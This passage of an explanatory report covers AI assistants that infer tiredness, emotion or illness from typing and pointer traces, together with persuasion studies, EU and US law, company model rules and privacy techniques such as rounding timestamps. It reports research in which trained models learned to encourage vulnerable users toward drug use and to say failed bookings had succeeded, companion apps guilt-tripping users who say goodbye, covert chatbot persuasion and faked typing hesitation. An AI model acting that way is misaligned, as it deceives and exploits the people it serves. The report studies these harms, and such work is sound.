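| Measure the reaction | Did the shopper buy within ten minutes? | Did the shopper buy the headphones and keep them for a month? |

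The two assistants collect the same data and reach the same conclusion, but their operators measure success differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each assistant serves 1,000 such shoppers. With the pressing message, 90 buy at once and 40 of them later return the headphones. With the offer to wait, 20 buy that night, 45 buy the next day, and five return them. The pressing message leads to more immediate sales, 90 compared with 20, but fewer people keep the headphones, 50 compared with 60. An operator who looked only at immediate sales would soon abandon the offer to wait.

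If only two pairs are left, telling the shopper gives them a reason to decide. It becomes manipulation if the claim is false, or if the assistant makes it only to people it judges too tired to think clearly. An assistant that instead offers tired shoppers the chance to wait is also open to criticism, because it has profiled people who never asked for that. A shop could offer everyone the chance to wait without recording anyone's pauses.

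The loop can work without an accurate estimate of the shopper's state. An operator who tries several messages on thousands of shoppers who reply slowly late at night can learn which sells best without knowing why they were slow. A signal too weak to justify a judgement about one person can still raise average sales.

### Training that rewards approval or engagement

A model could learn to press tired people without anyone writing the message or deciding to target them. If a developer trains a model to win approval or keep people talking, the training strengthens whatever replies achieve that. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small Meta model, which already had safety training, on ratings from other language models playing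 the users.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with almost everyone else. It identified them from a background description that hinted they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though other cues also worked. In another setting, users gave worse ratings when they were told that a booking tool had failed, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

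Williams and colleagues had trouble removing this behaviour. Mixing in safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then began talking people out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem.

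The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers had written the users' weaknesses into the scenarios. It shows that training can produce targeting but doesn't measure how often this happens. The cues were text rather than timing, but *ExPerT* passes typing measurements to a language model as text, so a model trained on approval could in principle learn to use those too.

Meta has since described training chatbots for engagement on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions of the underlying model and compared each with its predecessor for a week. Seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

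The signals Meta used included whether a person continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Meta trained a separate model to predict this from the conversation, and used its predictions, along with predicted thumbs-up reactions, to select replies for further training. Response time was therefore used at the last step of the loop, to measure success. The paper doesn't describe feeding anyone's typing rhythm into the chatbot.

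Training relied mainly on the preferences of trained human reviewers because these signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Nie and colleagues also found that too much optimization could reduce engagement. One version scored unusually well on the model that predicted people's preferences, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. The reported gains are in engagement, so they don't show whether users benefited from talking longer.

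### Companion apps that respond to goodbyes

A goodbye marks the moment when an app is about to lose someone's attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share with a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

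The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

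The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The average falls to 31% with Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, included. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret or a selfie. A few described the character physically holding the user back. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they seem to be part of the apps' normal behaviour rather than a response to a long relationship. The audit can't show whether the companies wrote instructions for this, trained for engagement, or simply used models that imitated clingy characters in fiction.

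To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot replied that it had one more thing to say before they left, people stayed for 98 seconds. The other manipulative replies kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

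People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite even when the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm. The experiment made everyone say goodbye at a set time, so it may not predict how long people stay when they really need to leave. In a final experiment, manipulative replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it.

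The apps in the audit reacted to written goodbyes. An assistant could also detect that someone is about to leave when their pointer moves towards the button that closes the tab, as in the FTC's hypothetical betting site. It could then try to keep them there before they said they were leaving.

### Typing indicators and artificial delay

An assistant can also send signals through its own timing. Three moving dots suggest that someone is composing a reply, and a pause before bad news can make a chatbot seem considerate. Some delays occur because the model needs time to compute, but a developer can also add them for effect.

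For *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built a chatbot that displayed ChatGPT's answers as if a person were typing them. In a small preliminary experiment, people compared a version that typed quickly, one that hesitated, and one that hesitated and edited its own words. They preferred the third, which they called natural and thoughtful and found more trustworthy. The version that only hesitated was the least popular, and some people called it "dumb".

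The same model wrote the answers for all three versions. The software had the finished answer before the display began, then added random pauses and changed randomly chosen words. The apparent second thoughts contained no information about how certain the answer was. That may be harmless in a game, but a financial adviser that pretended to weigh up a recommendation would be gaining trust through a false signal. Zhou and Hu also cite earlier research in which varied response times made people more willing to follow a chatbot's advice.

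A slower, more human-seeming assistant isn't necessarily more persuasive. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made an AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write only about 55 words. People found it more human, but it changed their opinions by 4.2 percentage points less than an unrestricted version that replied at once with nearly 300 words. The experiment combined both limits, so it doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The shorter messages may have mattered more, because they cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

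### How persuasive assistants are without behavioural traces

In the same series of experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations in which AI systems or people tried to change someone's mind with words alone. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In a separate test, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21 pence.

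The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI didn't need to detect tiredness to persuade people. But most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, a 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points.

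People in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a covert campaign. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Another group used a neutral chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

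Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, although a more sensitive three-question scale did detect a very small effect. The chatbot had few openings, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the topic mentioned. But people whose earlier chats offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though they encountered more than twice as many persuasive conversations. Passing remarks are also a weak form of argument. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

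Although this campaign was restrained, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but its campaign would also be easier to notice.

These results are reassuring about covert political persuasion, but less so about shopping. A shopping assistant doesn't have to wait for the subject of buying to come up, and a sale counts even if the customer changes their mind a week later. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect was about three times as large as the overall average among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. Those people may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish cause, but it fits the idea that influence is strongest just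 after the message.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that appeals to authority and emotion affected people's behaviour most, and that some of the effect remained a week later. It concludes that vulnerability depends on the wording and the situation and isn't necessarily a fixed trait. If so, an assistant that could detect when someone was vulnerable might influence them more than one that had only a profile of their personality.

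### What timing might add to text

Neither of the two large persuasion studies is known to have given its AI data on how people typed, paused or moved a pointer, so they can't show whether such data would make an assistant more persuasive. *ExPerT* offers a rough comparison from another task, in which typing data added modestly to what the text already revealed about expertise. The benefit may be different for persuasion, because knowing that someone hesitated helps only if a different message would work better on people who hesitate.

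A direct test would give three groups of people the same shopping assistant. The assistant would receive only text from the first group, text and real timings from the second, and text paired with somebody else's timings from the third. The third group is necessary because a prompt that mentions hesitation might make the assistant pushier with everyone. Only a difference between the second and third groups would show that the real timings helped. The test could measure outcomes as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did. Its experiments in finance, health and public policy recorded how often an AI used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed.

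If 12% of shoppers bought with somebody else's timings and 13% with their own, such a test would need about 17,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few university laboratories could afford that, but a large online shop could collect the data during ordinary business without publishing the result.

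## Legal rules and company norms

An online shop that tested urgent messages on hesitant customers would face separate legal questions about recording their pauses, drawing conclusions from them and acting on those conclusions. In the European Union, two main laws apply together. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act bans or restricts particular uses of AI. The United States has no general federal equivalent of either, so the rules depend largely on the state where a user lives.

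In February 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on how it interprets the AI Act's bans. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

### Collecting a trace

Under the GDPR, a keystroke log linked to someone's account is personal data. A company that records one needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. It must also explain why it wants the data, collect only what that purpose requires, and not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. A bank that records typing rhythm to spot intruders therefore can't simply pass the timings to its marketing department. Another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent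 before a website reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary to provide a service the person asked for.

The GDPR and the AI Act define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, data about how someone types or moves are biometric only if they can identify that person, and the strictest rules apply only if a company uses them to identify people. The AI Act's definition doesn't require that the data can identify anyone. The Commission's guidelines list finger contact with a keyboard among behavioural biometrics, along with walking and other movements, which suggests that pointer movements count too. An employer who used typing rhythm to guess which staff were annoyed would be handling biometric data under the AI Act, but probably not sensitive biometric data under the GDPR. A single nine-second pause is harder to classify because it may involve no movement.

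In the US, California's Consumer Privacy Act and Washington's My Health My Data Act both list "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as biometric data if they contain identifying information. DeepSeek's January 2025 privacy policy used the same phrase, so the company may have copied a legal category instead of describing a feature of its app. Illinois's biometric privacy law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but not typing.

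Washington's law is the stricter of the two that mention keystrokes. It treats biometric data as health data, requires consent to collect them unless the person has asked for a service that needs them, and lets people sue. California's law mostly gives people rights over data a company already holds, such as the right to see them or have them deleted.

### Inferring an illness

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their health, finances, preferences or behaviour. It doesn't ban profiling in general, but it gives health data extra protection, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use them.

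The Court of Justice has extended that protection to information a company could deduce. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published declarations that named people's partners. The Court ruled that a partner's name could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so publishing it counted as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 the Court ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

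None of these cases concerned typing, but together they suggest that a Parkinson's score is health data even if most of the people it flags are healthy. It's less clear whether keystroke timings are health data before anyone analyses them. If being able to infer a disease from the timings were enough, almost every typing log would be health data, because researchers have found signs of Parkinson's in ordinary typing.

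In the US, Washington State's law covers health information that an algorithm derives from other data, so it would probably apply to the same score. California counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, abilities or "psychological trends". Californians can therefore ask to see such inferences as well as the data behind them. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not ordinary chatbots.

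### The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education. The guidelines give typing as an example of such data. The ban doesn't cover judging someone's mood from the words they write, because the content of a text isn't biometric.

The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers "emotions or intentions", and the Commission applies the same definition to the ban. Software that used typing rhythm to predict which employees intended to resign could therefore be illegal. The ban also protects job applicants, so it might cover a recruitment test that treated hesitation as a sign that someone intended to deceive.

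The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, and would probably treat drunkenness the same way. Expertise is neither an emotion nor an intention, so a school could use a system like *ExPerT* to estimate how much students know without breaching this ban. The Act does have other rules for AI that evaluates learning.

There is an exception for medical and safety purposes, which the Commission interprets narrowly. It covers treatment or diagnosis with a certified medical device and the protection of life and health, but not the prevention of theft or fraud. An employer could monitor stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, for example, but couldn't use the results to judge their performance. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition in some training exercises, such as role-play for student actors, as long as the results don't affect anyone's grades or career.

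The Commission's examples show how much depends on the setting and on what the system infers:

| Use | Position under this ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A school uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention | Banned | The setting is education |
| A school tracks students' eyes in an online exam to detect cheating | Outside the ban | The software infers no emotion |
| The same exam software also looks for anxiety | Banned | Anxiety is an emotion |
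| Someone chooses a language app that infers emotions | Outside the ban | No school requires the app |
| An employer monitors staff for burnout or depression | Banned | General well-being isn't a medical or safety reason |
| Software warns a professional driver who is tired | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state |
| A shop infers customers' emotions from their typing | Outside the ban | Customers are neither staff nor students |

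The line between fatigue and emotion is hard to apply to typing data, because tiredness, stress and boredom can all slow a person down. A supplier could sell a "fatigue monitor" that mostly detected boredom. The guidelines warn against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". A regulator would still have to find out what the software responds to, and could usefully start with the labels used to train it.

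### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August that year, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action as of early 2026. Enforcement is also fragmented. For example, a draft Irish law would split it among bodies including the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection authority.

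Emotion recognition outside work and education is "high-risk" under the Act, so developers have to meet requirements on areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new start date for the rules as 2 December 2027. The delay also covers AI used in employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

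The amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people when a system is reading their emotions. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The duty also covers systems that use biometric data to sort people into categories, which could include a website that estimates age from pointer movements. ChatGPT's age prediction relies on account behaviour, which the Act doesn't treat as biometric.

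The Omnibus also gives companies more scope under data protection law to process data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That might help developers check whether a classifier misjudges disabled people. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 as part of a wider package that also included changes to the GDPR.

### Acting on an inference

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

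The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the guidelines, it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. That could include a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage drug use in the users most likely to reward the model for it. A developer has a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and the developer had taken suitable precautions.

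A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires a serious distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include tiredness, drunkenness or grief, so an assistant that picked out exhausted people would fall under this ban only if it also exploited a listed vulnerability, such as extreme poverty.

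The AI Act's requirement of significant harm excludes many ordinary sales tactics. If an assistant falsely tells a tired shopper that only two pairs of $240 headphones are left, losing $240 may not count as significant harm. EU consumer law is more likely to apply, because it bans misleading practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, without requiring significant harm. If the claim is true but the assistant makes it only to tired people, the legal position is less certain.

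The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested raise a similar problem, because a reply that keeps someone talking for an extra minute is unlikely to cause significant harm by itself. But under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up over time, and they describe a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent as a possible breach. A regulator would probably need evidence about long-term users as well as recordings of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes.

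The GDPR gives people some control over profiling without requiring them to prove manipulation. If they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop. They can also object to other profiling that a company justifies by its legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores loan applicants on how much they hesitate while filling in the form, even if a bank makes the final decision.

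US laws on pricing and chatbots mostly require disclosure or specific safeguards. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't ban the practice. New York also began regulating AI companions that month, and a California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Both laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted rewards designed to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision.

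### What AI companies' own rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the company promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining people's autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with its successor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these principles unchanged.

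OpenAI published the new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of the spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes a related passage saying that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants.

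The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also has a section on memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should distinguish what users have said from what the model has inferred. They shouldn't use information "merely because it is available", or treat a single request as a lasting preference. If a user asks how context affected an answer, the model should explain fully and accurately. *ExPerT* instructed its chatbot never to mention a user's expertise rating, but a chatbot that followed these rules couldn't conceal the rating from a user who asked about it.

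OpenAI states in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it aims to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Meta's published account of its AI characters, by contrast, describes training them to increase engagement.

Anthropic has similar rules in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude is meant to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Businesses that build products with Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency. The message about the last two pairs of headphones would break that rule if it were false.

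Rules for business customers deal more directly with sensitive inferences. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This rule closely follows the EU's ban but also applies to customers outside the EU. The policies also prohibit profiling people by their behaviour or biometric data to infer sensitive attributes.

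A model may not follow its developer's published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, despite the company's rules. The Spec also governs only the model's behaviour, so a model could follow it perfectly while the app that contains it logs every key press and separate software sets the price. Such rules protect users less than a law would, because the company writes them, decides whether to enforce them and can change them.

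### A tutor that notices frustration

Suppose an AI tutor infers from a student's uneven typing and repeated deletions that she is frustrated, and offers her an easier problem. If a school in the EU requires her to use the tutor, the ban on emotion recognition applies, even if the easier problem helps her. Her typing patterns are biometric data, frustration is an emotion, and helping her with algebra doesn't fall under the exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

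The ban doesn't apply if she chooses the same tutor for use at home. The company has to tell her that the system reads her emotions, and from December 2027 it will also have to meet the high-risk rules. The school could also avoid the ban by using a tutor that responds only to her words, such as "I give up", or one that estimates how much algebra she knows. In California, she could ask the company what it had inferred about her, but the state's privacy law doesn't ban the inference.

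### A shop that sets prices by hesitation

An online shop could offer a discount to customers who hesitate and charge everyone else the full price. The ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover this, because it protects only staff and students. The bans on manipulation and exploitation probably don't cover it either, since paying a few dollars more is rarely a significant harm.

Other EU rules still require the shop to have a legal basis for profiling its customers, who may be able to object. It must also tell them if it has used automated decision-making to personalise the price. If the shop infers from pointer movements that someone intends to leave, it may be running an emotion recognition system, because the AI Act's definition includes intentions. In that case it would have to tell customers about the system.

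New York's law would require a notice if the shop used personal data to set the price. But a customer could read the notice without learning that hesitation was the reason, or what other people paid. The shop might also argue that it hadn't personalised the price, because everyone had the same list price and only the discounts differed.

### An assistant that guesses someone has Parkinson's

If an assistant gives someone a Parkinson's score, the GDPR offers stronger protection than the AI Act. The Court's rulings suggest that the score is health data even if it is wrong, so the company would usually need explicit consent. If the company intended the assistant to diagnose the disease, EU rules on medical devices would apply as well.

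The AI Act bans using biometric data to infer someone's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, but not their health. Its ban on inferring emotions doesn't cover Parkinson's either, because the disease isn't an emotion. Its ban on exploiting a disability could apply if an assistant used a Parkinson's score to sell a patient a useless and expensive remedy, because that could cause significant harm.

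A company could also target people with Parkinson's without giving them a score. An advertising system might learn that people with uneven typing often buy a certain supplement, and advertise it to more of them, without storing the word "Parkinson's". Under the 2023 Meta ruling, the company's lack of interest in their health might not be a defence. But a regulator would first have to discover the pattern and show that it reveals something about health. In the US, people in Washington State would have more protection than those in states without a similar law.

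### Whether the bans should be broader

The main argument for broader bans is that the present ones depend too much on where people are and how much harm someone can prove. The AI Act cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability and how poorly it works across different people and situations. Those problems exist in shops as well as in schools. If the technology did become reliable, that would also be a reason to restrict it, because shops could use it to exploit people's weaknesses more effectively. Under a broader ban, regulators would also not have to show that each small attempt to influence someone caused significant harm.

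The usual reply is that some useful services must infer things about people. Banks compare typing rhythms to detect intruders, software can adjust a button's sensitivity for someone with a tremor, and chatbots estimate age to protect children. Extending the emotion ban to every setting while keeping its present exceptions could hinder some of these services. For example, the safety exception doesn't cover fraud, so a bank could no longer use pointer movements to infer that an applicant intended to deceive it.

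But these uses don't all need the same inferences. A bank can check whether a customer's typing matches earlier samples without judging their mood or health. People can often choose accessibility settings for themselves, so software doesn't have to guess whether they have a disability. None of the signals OpenAI lists for its age prediction involves keystrokes or pointer movements. The case for screening new applicants by their hesitation is weaker, given the poor results on rehearsed answers.

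Lawmakers could ban the use of behavioural traces to infer emotions, illness or momentary weakness for sales and persuasion in any setting, while still allowing identity checks, accessibility features and child protection. The ban would cover shops and sellers of remedies, but allow an AI tutor that someone chooses to use. But the same keystroke log can serve both permitted and banned purposes, so regulators would need access to a company's systems to see how it used the data.

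## Technical limits and audits

Technical limits can protect people even where the law is unclear or a regulator can't see inside a company's systems, because the company can't misuse data it never recorded. Data on a user's timing, typing and cursor movements starts on their device, passes through an app to a server, and may end up in a model's prompt, memory or training data. Designers can stop it at any of these points, and the earlier they do, the less users have to rely on the company to handle it properly.

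### Sending only the finished text

An app can ignore key events and transmit nothing until the person presses Send. The company then never receives hold times, flight times, deleted words or the pointer's path. The main drawback is that the app can't offer suggestions from a server as someone types. Such features leak timing even if the page contains no logging script. *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (Monaco and Tappert, 2016) points out that if an app sends a packet after every key, an eavesdropper on the network can time the typing. Google's search suggestions worked this way, and Althoff and colleagues timed keystrokes through the same kind of feature on Bing.

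Withholding key events doesn't hide reply latency. Suppose the server sends a question about Thursday and receives "Yes, that works" 12.5 seconds later. At the average speed Dhakal and colleagues measured, those 15 characters take about 3.5 seconds to type, which leaves a wait of about nine seconds. The server can also log when each message arrives, and those times can still reveal when someone works and sleeps. An app could obscure both the reply latency and the daily schedule by sending messages only at fixed times, but few people would tolerate that in a chat. A model that runs entirely on the user's device avoids the problem but is usually less capable.

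Browsers could also limit what a page may record. Leiva and colleagues suggest a "privacy budget" for mouse data, under which the browser would stop a script from following the pointer after a set number of seconds. The budget would have to be very small, because their classifier needed an average of only 25 pointer positions, or about four seconds of movement.

### Releasing one narrow result

Some useful features need a record of the user's movements. Software that enlarges buttons for someone with a tremor has to examine how the pointer moves, but it can do so on the device, delete the path and keep only the setting "large buttons". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, recommends limiting data in this way in its *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026). It gives the example of a proposed feature that would have let websites list every font on a visitor's computer,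 and an alternative that reveals only the font the visitor picks.

Processing data on the device uses its battery and computing power, and leaves the developer without raw data for finding errors. It also doesn't protect results that leave the device. If an app analyses typing locally and then sends "probable Parkinson's" to a server, the keystrokes stay private but the suspected illness is still revealed. Even results that look harmless can reveal a lot if the app sends one with every message, because the company can combine them into a profile.

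People who refuse to share a trace need protection too. According to W3C, refusal works best when a website can't tell it apart from other common situations. If an assistant's app sends "timing refused", it reveals another fact about the user. A blank field reveals less, because it could also mean that the user dictated or pasted the text, or has an old version of the app.

### Apple's accessibility setting

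In March 2019, iPhone users noticed a new setting called "Accessibility Events", which appeared to be on by default. Apple had designed it to help people who use a screen reader or switch device operate custom controls on web pages, such as an unusual slider. When someone adjusted the slider, the browser would send the page an "increase" or "decrease" event. This event could reveal to the page's operator that the visitor was probably using assistive technology.

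Axess Lab, an accessibility consultancy, collected some of the reactions to Apple's Accessibility Events feature. The accessibility specialist Léonie Watson called the feature "disability fingerprinting", and a screen-reader user feared it was a first step towards a separate web for disabled people. Others welcomed it. In the comments on AppleVis' *Apple Shares Information on its New Accessibility Events Feature* (2019), a blind accessibility consultant hoped that sites would use it to skip the puzzles that screen out bots, but worried that they would also send blind visitors to simpler, neglected versions of their pages.

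By 10 April, Apple had publicly explained that the switch was on but did nothing unless the user also turned on a second, experimental setting, which was off by default. Apple later moved the switch under that second setting. Apple's *About Accessibility Events* says that websites can't query whether someone uses a screen reader, but that developers might learn that some assistive technology is active when a visitor operates one of the custom controls.

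The project behind the feature has since replaced these events with artificial versions of ordinary browser events, which don't reveal assistive technology. W3C now tells designers not to create any feature that lets a site detect assistive technology, because the site could then restrict its service or expose vulnerable people to those who wish them harm. This principle covers explicit browser signals, but it can't remove the patterns that assistive technology leaves in ordinary events. One commenter on AppleVis pointed out that a knowledgeable developer could infer a disability from how someone used the site, even with the setting off.

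### Rounding timestamps

Browsers already round the times they give to web pages. W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2026), a draft standard, requires steps of at least 100 microseconds, or five microseconds for pages that the browser isolates from other sites. Chrome has applied the 100-microsecond limit on all platforms since version 91, according to Chrome for Developers' *Aligning timers with cross origin isolation restrictions*. The rounding is meant to stop websites from stealing data by timing the computer's internal operations. It does almost nothing to disguise typing, because the timing differences between people are often 10 milliseconds or more, at least 100 times the 100-microsecond step.

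Tor Browser, which is designed for anonymity, went much further. According to a proposal filed with Mozilla, it rounded the times visible to a page, including event timestamps, to the nearest 100 or 250 milliseconds.

Even such coarse rounding leaves averages largely intact. Suppose one person holds every key for 110 milliseconds and another for 120, and the browser rounds each timestamp down to a multiple of 100. Every hold now appears to last either 100 or 200 milliseconds, depending on when the press happened to fall. For the first person, 90% of holds appear as 100 and 10% as 200. For the second, the split is 80% and 20%:

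- first person: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 milliseconds
- second person: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120 milliseconds

Given enough keystrokes, the exact averages can be recovered from rounded times. Rounding is better at hiding how much a person's hold times vary. If they all lie between 100 and 200 milliseconds, the rounded holds depend only on their average, however much the real ones vary. That would obscure the unevenness that the neuroQWERTY index uses to detect Parkinson's disease.

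Rounding keystroke timings barely changes long pauses. Condrey's authorship test rounds the intervals between keys to steps of 5 milliseconds, which can change a 100-millisecond interval by up to 5% but changes a planning pause of more than a second by less than 0.5%. Steps of this size therefore do not conceal hesitation. Condrey hopes that they will hide a writer's identity while preserving the evidence of composing. However, the paper's graph of that trade-off is a projection, and Condrey cites earlier work in which coarsening the clock to 15 milliseconds raised the error of identity checks by only 4.2%.

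### Adding random delay

A program can also hold back each key event for a random time before passing it on. This disguises a single keystroke well but an average badly. Suppose the program adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds to each measurement, and an observer averages 2,500 keystrokes, or roughly 500 words:

error in the average = 50 ÷ √2,500 = 50 ÷ 50 = 1 millisecond

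If two people's timing differs by a stable 10 milliseconds, added noise hides the difference in any one keystroke, but averaging over many keystrokes reveals it. To keep an error of 10 milliseconds in the average over 2,500 keystrokes, the noise would need a standard deviation of half a second, which would make typing very frustrating. Average typing speed is even harder to hide. Delaying one key lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it by the same amount, so the delays nearly cancel out over a long message.

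Monaco and Tappert tested random delays on three public collections of typing, from 101 to 127 people each. Their program released the keys in the original order, and a classifier tried to identify the typist:

| Average delay | Short passphrases | Copied text | Free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 86% | 71% |
| About 26 ms | 41% | 79% | 62% |
| About 54 ms | 27% | 67% | 51% |
| About 125 ms | 16% | 53% | 36% |
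| About 400 ms | 12% | 46% | 30% |
| About 880 ms | 11% | 44% | 28% |

According to the paper's summary, a delay of 25 milliseconds, too short to notice, cuts identification by about 20%, and halving it usually takes a delay of 500 milliseconds. Random guessing would have identified the right person about 1% of the time. The results in the paper's table are more uneven, with an average delay of 54 milliseconds halving the success rate for passphrases and one of nearly 900 milliseconds not quite halving it for copied text. The copied samples were several times longer than the passphrases, which gave the classifier more keystrokes to average. The delays barely affected the classifier's guesses about age and gender, which were already poor without them.

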